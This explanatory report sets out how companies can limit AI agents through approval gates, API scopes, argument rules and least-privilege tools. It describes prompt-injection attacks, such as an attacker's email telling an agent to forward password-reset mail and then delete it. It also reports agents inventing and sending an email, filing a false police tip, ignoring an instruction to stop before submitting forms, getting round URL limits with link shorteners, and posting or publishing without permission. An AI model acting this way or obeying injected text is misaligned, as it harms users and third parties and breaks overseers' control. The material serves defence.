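The expiry date does a lot of the work here, but it is not enough by itself. Someone who receives an administrator role for one hour can use that hour to create a permanent role, and the expiry will remove only the first. An end date also can't recall files that the person has already copied. An agent should therefore make grants without individual approval only under these conditions:

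- The role does not let its holder grant access, manage credentials or change security settings.
- The recipient is a person. The agent cannot grant anything to itself, to another agent or to a blueprint.
- People decide which roles are available and for how long, and the agent cannot edit either.
- Software confirms from company records that the person who asked is responsible for the resource. The agent's word for it does not count.
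- The system withdraws the access on the end date, whether or not the agent is still running.

Under the second condition, an agent may still ask for more access for itself, as long as someone else decides. Microsoft has a procedure for this. A company can bundle group memberships, application permissions and directory roles into what Microsoft calls an access package. An agent can request a package for itself, or its owner or an administrator can do so. Each agent can have a human sponsor, who gets a notice when the access is about to expire and can renew it or let it lapse. (Just-in-time elevation takes the same idea further and grants a permission for a single task.)

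Access packages meet the conditions only if the company fills them with suitable roles. A package that contains the AI Administrator role would be dangerous even if the access expired. Microsoft blocks agents from holding EntitlementManagement.ReadWrite.All, the Graph permission for managing these packages, so an agent that can request a package cannot use that permission to add a stronger role to it first.

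For the onboarding agent, granting the contractor ordinary access to the project application for the length of the contract meets the conditions if the manager runs the project. If the manager wants the contractor to administer the application, the agent should pass the request to a person, because administrators can usually give other people access.

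## Why are messages that leave the organisation gated?

An email from an agent can do harm in three ways. It can disclose information that the company cannot get back, commit or embarrass the company, or deceive or burden the recipient. A check designed for one of these harms can easily miss the others.

Disclosure gets the most attention from security teams, since a company cannot recall a salary file once a supplier has it.

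A message can also bind the sender without revealing anything secret. An agent might promise a refund, accept a price or confirm a delivery date, and the recipient may reasonably rely on it. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes a minor case in which a user, Annica Benning, let an agent handle her dinner reservations. It booked a table for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about those plans. Benning had to tell the agent to cancel and to ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 per person, which the restaurant did. A scan for confidential data would not have flagged the booking.

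Harm to recipients is the easiest kind of harm for a company to overlook, because the people affected work elsewhere and may never complain. A false report wastes an official's time, and badly targeted follow-up emails can waste the time of thousands of people.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

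Suppose an attacker emails an agent and tells it to forward its user's password-reset messages to a certain address and then delete them. The harness gives the model this email in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell which has authority. If the agent obeys, it finds the messages in the user's private mailbox and sends them out.

An attacker can use an agent to steal private data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to the data, and can send it outside the organisation. If the agent never reads outsiders' text, it never receives the attacker's instructions, and if it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. An agent that can't send anything out may still collect private messages, and could delete them, but it can't deliver them to the attacker.

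GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, offered a connector for agents that combined three abilities in a single tool. An agent could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and propose code changes in a way that exposed what it had found there. Willison also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, among the products in which researchers had just demonstrated the same kind of attack, and names more than a dozen earlier cases. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. They found this easier than stopping the model from following hidden instructions, which is a good argument for gating outgoing messages.

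Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. The rule is broader than Willison's list because it covers any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file or granting a role, as well as sending a message.

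Meta applies the rule to an email assistant and finds three ways to make it safer. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. It could work without access to sensitive data, for example in a test environment. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's access can also change partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

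Both sources date from 2025, and some newer models resist prompt injection far better. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attack scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Even without permission checks, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. However, the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and attacks tuned on the current ones might succeed more often. Sending email also costs an attacker almost nothing. At a 0.09% success rate, a thousand emails would produce about one success, so the combination still needs a gate where the data is valuable.

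### Harmful messages without an attacker

Agents also send harmful messages when nobody is attacking them. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes, which several cases from 2026 illustrate.

In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox. The model sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model often found unwanted ways around impossible tasks, even when its instructions discouraged this. Anthropic has since released newer models, but an invented email from any model can be hard for a reviewer to catch, because it may look ordinary and the reviewer would have to search for the original to discover that it doesn't exist.

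In another test, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days after the model made it.

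The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the instructions. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Most of these prohibitions protect the person running the agent, whereas a false tip does that person no harm but could mislead a murder investigation.

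The agent also seems to have complied with Meta's rule. Meta lists as acceptable a research assistant that browses the open web and fills in forms, provided it has no access to private data. This assistant has little to leak, but it can still give false information to whoever reads the form.

In one evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted forms several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page. An instruction to stop before the last step works only if the agent recognises that step, so a gate has to block the submission itself until someone approves it.

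The other two cases come from real use. Shane Mac, who runs the software company XMTP Labs, had given one personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connected another to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. His account balances then appeared in a company channel, where other executives could see them for about two hours. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian news report, says instead that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. Under either explanation, read-only access did not keep the balances private, because it only prevented changes to the bank accounts.

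At Anthropic, an employee's Claude agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The company's automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the employee what to do next. Both the invented email and the attempt to publish the report followed a failed step. An agent that cannot complete a task as planned may choose a recipient or destination its user never considered, so approval for the original plan should not cover the fallback.

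These cases do not show how often agents send harmful messages. Companies and journalists selected them because they were striking, and nobody has published a count of the messages that agents sent without trouble over the same period.

### What counts as outside

Many companies start by gating the email tool, but an agent can still reach outsiders in other ways. Willison notes that a tool can leak data if it can make a web request, load an image or give the user a link to click. For example, an agent can put a customer's name in the address of an image, and the server hosting it will record the name when the agent requests the image.

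Agents can leak private information without intending to. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Whoever runs such a service receives the full address, including any private information in it.

The table lists seven common routes that can look internal.

| Route | Why it can look internal | What software should check |
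|---|---|---|
| Chat channel or folder with guests | It sits in the company's own system | Whether any member has a guest account |
| Mailing list | Its address uses the company's domain | Every member, including members of lists inside the list |
| Forwarding rule | The agent itself sends nothing | The destination when anyone creates or edits the rule |
| Shared link | The file stays in the company's storage | Who can open the link |
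| Calendar invitation | The agent only edits its user's calendar | The attendees, and any notes or attachments they will receive |
| Web form | The agent appears to be browsing | Which site receives the data, and whether this step submits it |
| Public repository | The upload command is the same as for a private one | Whether the public can see the repository |

Anthropic has built the last of these checks into Claude Code. Before the agent uploads code or proposes a change, the automated reviewer looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because it couldn't distinguish a routine upload from a leak by the command alone.

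A company has to check recipients when the agent sends the message, because mailing list membership changes. A list that was internal in March may include an outside consultant by June. Adding a guest to a channel can also disclose months of old messages if the chat system lets new members read the history. The agent sends no message in that case, so a company should treat the invitation as both a permission grant and a disclosure.

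If the software cannot determine who will receive a message, the safest default is to treat it as external. This will sometimes misclassify internal messages, such as those sent to a subsidiary with its own email domain, but an administrator can add that domain to a list of internal ones.

A gate that covers only one way of doing something can also fail if the agent has another way to do it. Benning told Mint that her agent sends her an approval link before it pays by credit card, but it bought a bikini without her approval because it could pay with store credit. A company that gates email but not calendar invitations has a similar gap, since an invitation can carry the same text to the same customer.

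Internal messages can also cause harm. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that a Meta employee asked an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply without being asked. The colleague followed its advice, which gave some engineers access to systems they should not have been able to use. Companies still have good reason to gate external messages first, because they can correct an internal post and reach everyone who read it. But an agent's internal advice about access or security settings deserves review too.

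### What approval cannot undo

Rejecting a message does not remove what the agent read before drafting it. This applies to OpenAI's agent that summarises customer cases, for example. If a support agent drafts a reply that mentions a customer's illness and a reviewer rejects it, the note about the illness is still in the session. The agent could include the same detail in a web search, a calendar entry or its next draft.

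An email's text may already have left the company's own systems by the time a reviewer rejects it. OpenAI explains that when the model runs on a provider's servers, the results of tool calls may go to that provider. A contract normally covers this transfer, but the reviewer has no say in it.

Reviewers also see much less than the agent has read. For example, an agent might write in a draft that a product will be available "from early May". The reviewer cannot tell from the draft whether the date came from the public website, which would be fine, or from a confidential planning document that the agent had opened.

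A company therefore has to limit what an agent reads as well as what it sends. The support agent could open only the file of the customer whose case it is handling, and the part about the illness could stay closed unless the case requires it. Once an agent opens a file labelled confidential, the harness could also remove the agent's external tools for the rest of the session, much like the one-way switch that Meta describes. This depends on accurate labels, and in many companies most files have none.

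### Refusing without asking

Anthropic's automated reviewer treats data exfiltration, the transfer of code or secrets to an external destination, more strictly than most other risks. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. But Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve exfiltration, so a user who wants the transfer has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Companies can add other actions to the same category, and the reviewer will then block them even if an employee asks for them.

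Anthropic does not explain why exfiltration belongs there. One likely reason is that asking users for permission offers weak protection, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That may be tolerable for reversible actions, but a single careless approval can publish a password.

Prompt injection makes asking the user for approval even less reliable. Hidden instructions that control the agent may also influence how it describes the transfer, perhaps as a routine backup. Refusing the transfer outright leaves the attacker no approval request to word persuasively. Requiring people to run the command themselves also makes it harder to approve a transfer without thinking.

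The strict rule can block legitimate transfers, such as when a developer publishes open-source code or gives a supplier an error log. The check on destinations should prevent many of these refusals, but some developers will have to do by hand what the agent could have done. The rule also doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks, because the reviewer can only refuse a transfer that it identifies as exfiltration.

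Much office mail is meant to send information to outsiders, so refusing every outgoing message would not work. A company could still refuse to let an agent send a few things it should never need to send, such as passwords, access tokens and exports of the whole customer database, and require approval for less clear cases.

### Agents that answer customers

One objection to gating every external message is that it makes a customer-service agent pointless. If an agent writes 2,000 replies a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each, the reviews take more than 33 hours, or about a full working day for four people. Customers also wait longer. The reviewers would probably stop reading carefully long before the end of the day, so the company might delay its replies without gaining much safety.

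The objection is right when a person has to approve each message. But the independent check that OpenAI recommends before an agent contacts customers doesn't have to be done by a person. Ordinary software can apply several limits without slowing replies much.

**Approved recipients.** Meta accepts a list of trusted recipients as an alternative to checking each draft. This suits the onboarding agent's welcome pack, because the personnel department already has the contractor's address. Customer service is harder, because the customer who receives the reply also wrote the untrusted message that the agent read. A malicious customer who asks for someone else's records may already be an approved recipient. The firm should therefore also confirm the customer's identity and restrict the agent to that customer's records, so that an attacker who takes control of the agent can obtain only their own.

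A similar restriction works for web access. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should visit only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself, so that it cannot hide a customer's details in an address.

The company can write templates for common replies and let the agent choose one. Software fills in the order number and delivery date from the company's records. This leaves little room for leaks or invented promises, although the agent can still choose the wrong template and confirm a cancellation that the customer never requested. A template with a large free-text field is hardly safer than an ordinary email. Questions that fit no template have to go to a person or to an agent under stricter limits.

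A rate limit caps the number of messages an agent can send per hour. If the agent starts writing to everyone in the address book, the cap protects recipients from a flood of mail and gives the company time to notice. It does little to prevent disclosure, because one email with an attachment can contain the whole customer list. Limiting the size and number of attachments helps more with that.

Holding each message for ten minutes before sending it gives time to cancel a mistake, but only if a person or program looks for one in that time. A short delay would not have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took more than two months to discover. A delay is most useful when another check runs in the meantime, such as comparing every promised refund with the company's records. It suits email much better than live chat, where customers expect an answer within seconds.

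A firm can combine these limits so that software releases most replies and people review only the exceptions. A reply about a delivery date, written from a template and sent to the address on the order, needs no individual approval. A person should still decide whether to release a message that offers compensation, changes a contract, attaches a file from outside the template or goes to an address the firm has not used before. If those cases make up 2% of the 2,000 replies, a reviewer gets 40 a day and has time to open the customer's file before deciding.

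## What can an API scope limit, and what can it not?

A scope limits the kinds of API call a program can make and, to some extent, the data it can reach. Microsoft Graph permission names combine a resource, an operation and an optional constraint. For example, Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy lets a program manage only the applications it creates or owns. This pattern doesn't cover the content of a particular call, so Mail.Send lets a program send any message to any recipient.

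### Nine mail permissions

The table compares the main mail scopes of Microsoft Graph and Gmail.

| Scope | Whose mailbox | Read mail | Write drafts | Delete mail | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.Read, delegated | The signed-in user's | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mail.Read, application | Everyone's | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mail.ReadWrite, delegated | The signed-in user's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
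| Mail.ReadWrite, application | Everyone's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail.Send, delegated | The signed-in user's | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mail.Send, application | Everyone's | No | No | No | Yes |
| gmail.readonly | The consenting user's | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.compose | The consenting user's | Drafts only | Yes | Drafts only | Yes |
| gmail.send | The consenting user's | No | No | No | Yes |

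Through domain-wide delegation, a Google Workspace administrator can let a program use a Gmail scope on behalf of any user in the company. Gmail has no separate application version of its scopes, but the access gmail.send gives under this setting is about as broad as that of Microsoft's Mail.Send held as an application permission.

Microsoft's scope for writing drafts, Mail.ReadWrite, does not allow sending. The variant for shared mailboxes also "Does not include permission to send mail", according to the Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer reference page *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*. Gmail's gmail.compose scope allows both drafting and sending. If a company wants an agent to prepare replies that only a person can send, it can withhold Mail.Send on Microsoft 365. On Gmail, the agent's token would allow sending, so the company has to remove the send tool from the harness or put a gate in front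 of it.

Microsoft's scope for drafting, Mail.ReadWrite, also lets an agent delete the whole inbox. Neither provider offers a general scope that allows only writing drafts. An agent without Mail.Send can still cause mail to go out through other scopes. MailboxSettings.ReadWrite lets it create rules that forward messages, and Calendars.ReadWrite lets it invite outsiders to meetings.

Microsoft has recently added a separate scope for changing the contents of messages that are no longer drafts, described in Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer's *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*. The separation is sensible because an agent that can edit received mail could alter the bank details in a supplier's invoice before anyone pays it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* advises administrators to check which applications hold Mail.ReadWrite and, where there is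 a good reason, move them to the new permissions before 31 December.

### One mailbox, one team or one site

An application permission normally covers the whole organisation, but Microsoft has tools that narrow some of them to particular resources.

In Exchange Online, role-based access control for applications can limit which mailboxes an application sends from. An administrator registers the application in Exchange, defines a set of mailboxes, and assigns a role such as "Application Mail.Send" that applies only to that set. Exchange adds this role to the permissions the application already has. If someone has also consented to the ordinary Mail.Send permission for the whole company, the application can still send from every mailbox until an administrator removes that permission.

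In Microsoft Teams, resource-specific consent lets a team owner grant an application permissions for that team alone. The developer lists the permissions in the application's package, and the owner grants them by installing the application. Microsoft supports this for only some features, including teams, chats and messages. Resource-specific consent moves the decision from a central administrator to someone who knows the team but may know less about security.

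SharePoint's Sites.Selected permission gives an application no access until an administrator names a site and chooses read, write or full control for it.

These tools take some technical skill. In *Microsoft Graph API permission*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, MagiCapSss (2026) asked how to restrict an application to one mailbox and one team in an organisation without a dedicated IT department. According to both accepted answers, Microsoft's administration pages offered no complete way to do this, and the administrator would need PowerShell (a command-line tool) or direct API calls. They suggested delegated permissions as the easier alternative. A small firm that needs a background agent may well leave the broad permission in place.

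Restricting an API scope to particular resources limits which resources an agent can reach, but not what it can do with them. If a firm confines its onboarding agent to the personnel department's mailbox, the agent can no longer send mail as the chief executive, but it can still send a contractor's passport scan from that mailbox to any address.

### Recipients and roles

The Mail.Send and gmail.send scopes both allow an agent to send messages inside and outside the organisation. Administrators can restrict recipients separately in the mail system. In Exchange, they can write a rule that rejects messages from a given mailbox to outside addresses, and in Google Workspace, they can restrict the domains with which a group of users exchanges mail. These restrictions work well for an agent with its own mailbox. If the agent sends as an employee, they also stop that employee from writing to customers.

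The scope for assigning app roles has the same weakness. A program that holds AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All to add contractors to one project can also give anyone any other role. Microsoft's systems have three partial exceptions:

- If a program holds the scope as a delegated permission, a user who cannot grant application permissions for Microsoft Graph cannot do so through the program either.
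- A custom directory role can let its holder consent only to permissions that a written policy allows. This does not help an agent directly, because Microsoft does not let agents hold custom roles, but a separate program that makes grants for the agent could use it.
- On Azure, an administrator can attach a condition to someone's right to assign roles. The condition can specify which roles the person or program may assign, and to whom.

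The Azure condition checks the values inside the request, which an ordinary scope cannot do. An agent's software can apply the same kind of check to any tool.

### Rules on the arguments of a call

*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a bank transfer. OAuth, the standard behind scopes and consent, lets a user permit transfers in general, but the user's task may require only a transfer of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same system, argues that finer scopes would not solve this problem. If the task is to pay the amount on an approved invoice, the provider cannot define a scope for that amount in advance because it has never seen the invoice.

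Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common agent frameworks by default treat giving a model a tool as if it were authorisation to use it. A rule on arguments instead makes authorisation depend on the contents of each call.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a small language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions and can specify what happens if the system blocks the call. In that language, a firm whose domain is firm.example could allow mail only to its own staff like this:

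```
allow send_email
when { to.length == 1 and
         to[0] match "^[A-Za-z0-9._-]+@firm\.example$",
       cc.length == 0,
       bcc.length == 0 },
fallback return "This agent may write only to colleagues."
```

The rule allows a message with exactly one recipient at the firm's domain and nobody copied. The dollar sign requires the address to end there. Without it, the rule would also accept an address at firm.example.evil.example, a domain an outsider could own. The limit of one recipient keeps the rule short, because Progent's published grammar lets a rule check the first or second item of a list but has no expression for "every item".

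Progent applies its rules in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's task and the available tools and writes the first set of rules. At this point it has seen nothing from outsiders.
2. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules. It applies rules that forbid first, then those that allow, and blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. After a tool call, the language model decides whether the rules might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result, and reads the result only if it goes on to draft new rules.
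4. A solver, a program that answers questions of formal logic, determines whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not.

A change to the rules takes effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the new rules would allow. A change that would allow any new call needs approval. Hidden text may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't expand the agent's permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves the expansion.

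In the Progent paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, which are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user on Slack. The rules for reading mail and posting to Slack expand the agent's permissions, so they need approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow automatically to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows the agent to send email, and the agent still posts the summary.

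To keep messages within its own domain for every task, a company has to add rules that forbid other recipients. Progent checks the company's fixed rules first, but if they neither allow nor forbid a call, it applies the rules that the model wrote for the task. If the company only had a rule allowing messages to colleagues, the model could still write one allowing messages to a stranger.

### How well argument rules stop attacks

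Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the content an agent reads during banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

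In these runs, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. In further runs on AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and with careful human review of the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

GPT-4o is an old model and easy to attack. Claude Sonnet 4 is also old but better at ignoring hidden instructions. Progent's rules still reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against it from 6.8% to 0.5%.

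Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the rules. The rule for firm.example checks the recipient but not the message text, so a hidden instruction could make the agent send a colleague false bank details. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

Later papers report even better results. *Beyond OAuth* reports that its system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call on AgentDojo and in a separate deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Submitting a task to that system authorises only the operations the task implies. *AgentCap* (2026) tests its system more carefully. Its developers wrote their rules from the descriptions of tools and tasks and froze them before the evaluation, so the rules could not be adjusted to the attacks. The rules also prevent an agent from holding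 certain dangerous pairs of permissions at the same time.

However, the person writing rules for a benchmark can read every task in advance. A company's employees will ask for things that nobody listed, and then either a model has to guess the rules or someone with time has to write them.

### Choosing the smallest scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the scopes that providers already publish instead of hand-written rules. It doesn't examine the arguments in API calls, but it tries to give the agent the smallest set of scopes for each task and keeps the user's real credentials from the agent.

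MiniScope first collects the API methods that each scope allows. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy. When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver selects scopes by minimising

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods the scope allows. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan. MiniScope then prompts the user to grant any selected scope the agent lacks. It checks each later call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's credentials only if the call passes.

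Choosing scopes can be difficult because several may allow the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar. Scope names aren't a reliable guide either. Microsoft says that Mail.ReadWrite includes everything Mail.Read can do, but Zhu and colleagues found that the methods published for Mail.ReadWrite did not include all those published for Mail.Read.

The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. They compared its choices with those of language models told to pick the fewest permissions. Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched MiniScope's choice in 70–83% of cases, while two open models matched it in 20–34%. Depending on the model and the type of task, the language models' choices allowed between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's.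 MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

The comparison measures agreement with MiniScope's own flawed definition of "smallest". In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events supports more methods than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks it as broader and more sensitive, although most companies would worry more about private events. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops, so its results can't be compared with Progent's.

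Zhu and colleagues used a solver to audit connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although the interface listed only reading functions. These findings date from late 2025, and the vendors may have changed the connectors since.

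MiniScope does not restrict recipients, so once a user allows an agent to post on Slack, the agent can message anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a future version could read the recipient from the agent's plan and limit the permission to that person or channel. They left this out because users asked to approve every detail may stop reading the requests.

### Arguments in the OAuth standard

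OAuth has an extension that can carry this kind of detail in the authorisation itself. RFC 9396, published in 2023 under the title *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, lets an application describe the access it wants as structured data. A mail provider could define a type of request such as this one:

```
{
  "type": "outgoing_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient_domains": ["firm.example"]
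}
```

An application can request a token that allows it to send mail only within the firm's domain. The authorisation server can show this limit to the user, who approves only internal mail. The API receives the approved details with the token, or looks them up, and refuses messages to any other domain. This kind of request is best known for its use in payments, where it specifies an amount, a currency and a payee.

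This limit applies to every program that uses the token, while a rule in the harness applies only to calls that pass through the harness. But RFC 9396 defines a format, not the types of access, so the example works only if the mail provider defines the "outgoing_mail" type and enforces it. The scopes in the table above are plain names without such fields. Until providers offer scopes that can limit recipients, a company has to check recipients in its own software or in the mail system.

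Access to things that don't exist yet is also hard to authorise in detail. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers permitted calls that return a new resource or account. For example, an agent with permission to create a project folder may receive a link that gives access to whatever people later put in it. The authorisation may cover creating the folder but not specify who can use the link.

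### Predicting what a task needs

Narrow scopes and argument rules depend on somebody knowing what the agent will need. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested whether models can work this out. They gave each model a task and a computer environment and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. The test had 120 tasks, and people had reviewed the correct answers.

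Leading models often left out permissions the task required and, in the same answer, granted unnecessary or sensitive access. More reasoning did not fix this, but made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake, granting either too much or too little. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) concludes that authority is not a single quantity that someone can simply raise or lower. A company that tells its model to be stricter may get more failed tasks without removing the dangerous permissions.

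Yan and colleagues split the job into two steps. A model first simulated the task and listed everything the task might need, then checked whether the task justified each item and how sensitive the item was. This split reduced successful attacks on all the models tested. It also raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little access.

Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need when weaker ones are available. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) adds that in this test the problem grew worse after temporary failures. An agent may respond to a brief network error by trying a more powerful tool.

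Training may help agents grant narrower permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to give each helper agent only the access it needs. In one task about a disputed land boundary, the untrained model gave the helper that studied satellite images a whole folder and three tools. The trained model gave it two images, one data file and permission to read them. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four. This is only one case, but it shows that tighter permissions need not make an agent less useful.

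Even a perfect prediction of the permissions an agent needs for one task may be wrong for the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming assistant with access to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A common type of token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A narrow token would be safer, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

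One proposal gives the agent a small baseline of access and lets it borrow more for a short time, within a budget and limits set by its owner. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Each minute, the system deducts from the budget the total weight of the borrowed permissions multiplied by 1 / (1 − φ), plus an extra amount for repeated requests, where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. If the forbidden combination is the three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one property and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third property however much of the budget is left.

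The agent sees these costs while it plans. In the build example, reading the code first and then borrowing write access for six minutes costs 93 units, while borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested whether agents respond to the costs. The rule that refuses forbidden combinations is the more dependable part of the proposal because it doesn't depend on how the agent responds.

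### Tasks with no single minimum

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish the permissions for each API call. A sufficient set of permissions is minimal for a task if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows, so a task can have two minimal sets, each allowing something the other does not.

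Xu found more than one minimal set of permissions for about 30% of Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of Google tasks, using tasks built from the structure of these tables. Rates for real requests may differ, because employees don't ask for work in the way an API groups its methods. But the problem affects common operations such as editing a message in a Teams channel, which a program can do with a minimal permission that reaches 6 endpoints (the addresses of individual API operations) or with another that reaches 265.

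The choice of scope can also depend on whether reading data or changing it is the greater danger. To manage application registrations, a program can hold Application.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something. It can instead hold AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All, which together reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which change anything. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope does, would choose Application.ReadWrite.All, which Microsoft blocks for agents.

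Microsoft's risk ratings often don't distinguish between permissions that allow the same task. For example, a program can list and create delegated permission grants using a permission that reaches 11 endpoints or one that reaches 355, and Microsoft gives both its highest risk level.

Xu then asked six leading models to choose the permissions that granted the least extra authority from lists that mixed minimal and larger sets. In 1,708 decisions, the models chose a minimal set 99.0% of the time, but chose the set that allowed the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was better than the chosen one on at least one of Xu's four measures of risk and no worse on the others. In a separate test with only minimal sets, the models chose the narrowest set 54.6% of the time, and 79.9% of the time when told how many operations each set allowed.

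A permission request that shows only the agent's choice can therefore hide a better alternative. Xu recommends showing all the minimal permission sets to whoever approves the grant. For the application registrations, an administrator would see that one option includes 153 endpoints that can make changes and the other includes 20, and could choose the pair of permissions that mostly allows reading.

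## How do approvals and scopes work together?

A company makes two kinds of decision about what an agent may do. An administrator who consents to the Mail.Send scope lets the agent send mail until someone withdraws the consent. When Alice approves an email at a gate, her decision covers only that email. Because both decisions may be made by clicking "Accept", people may be tempted to treat one as a substitute for the other.

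Consent can't replace approval, because the scope allows any recipient and any text, and an administrator who consents in March doesn't know what the agent will try to send in June. A narrow scope is still necessary when people approve each action, because people make mistakes and the scope determines how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose Alice carelessly lets an agent run a script it has written. With Mail.Send as a delegated permission, the script can send mail only as Alice, but with the application permission it can send mail as anyone in the company.

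A rough formula shows how approvals and scopes combine:

expected harm = harmful actions proposed × share approved × damage per action

An approval gate reduces the share of harmful actions that go ahead, and a narrow scope limits the damage each one can do. If an agent proposes ten harmful emails a year and its reviewer stops eight, two still go out. Either of those could leak the customer list if the agent can attach any company file. If the agent can open only the welcome pack, that is the only file it could attach.

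### Four layers in ChatGPT's Outlook app

Suppose Alice asks ChatGPT to use the support team's shared mailbox to answer a customer. Whether it can send the reply depends on Microsoft consent, the actions her company has enabled, her own mailbox rights and an approval prompt.

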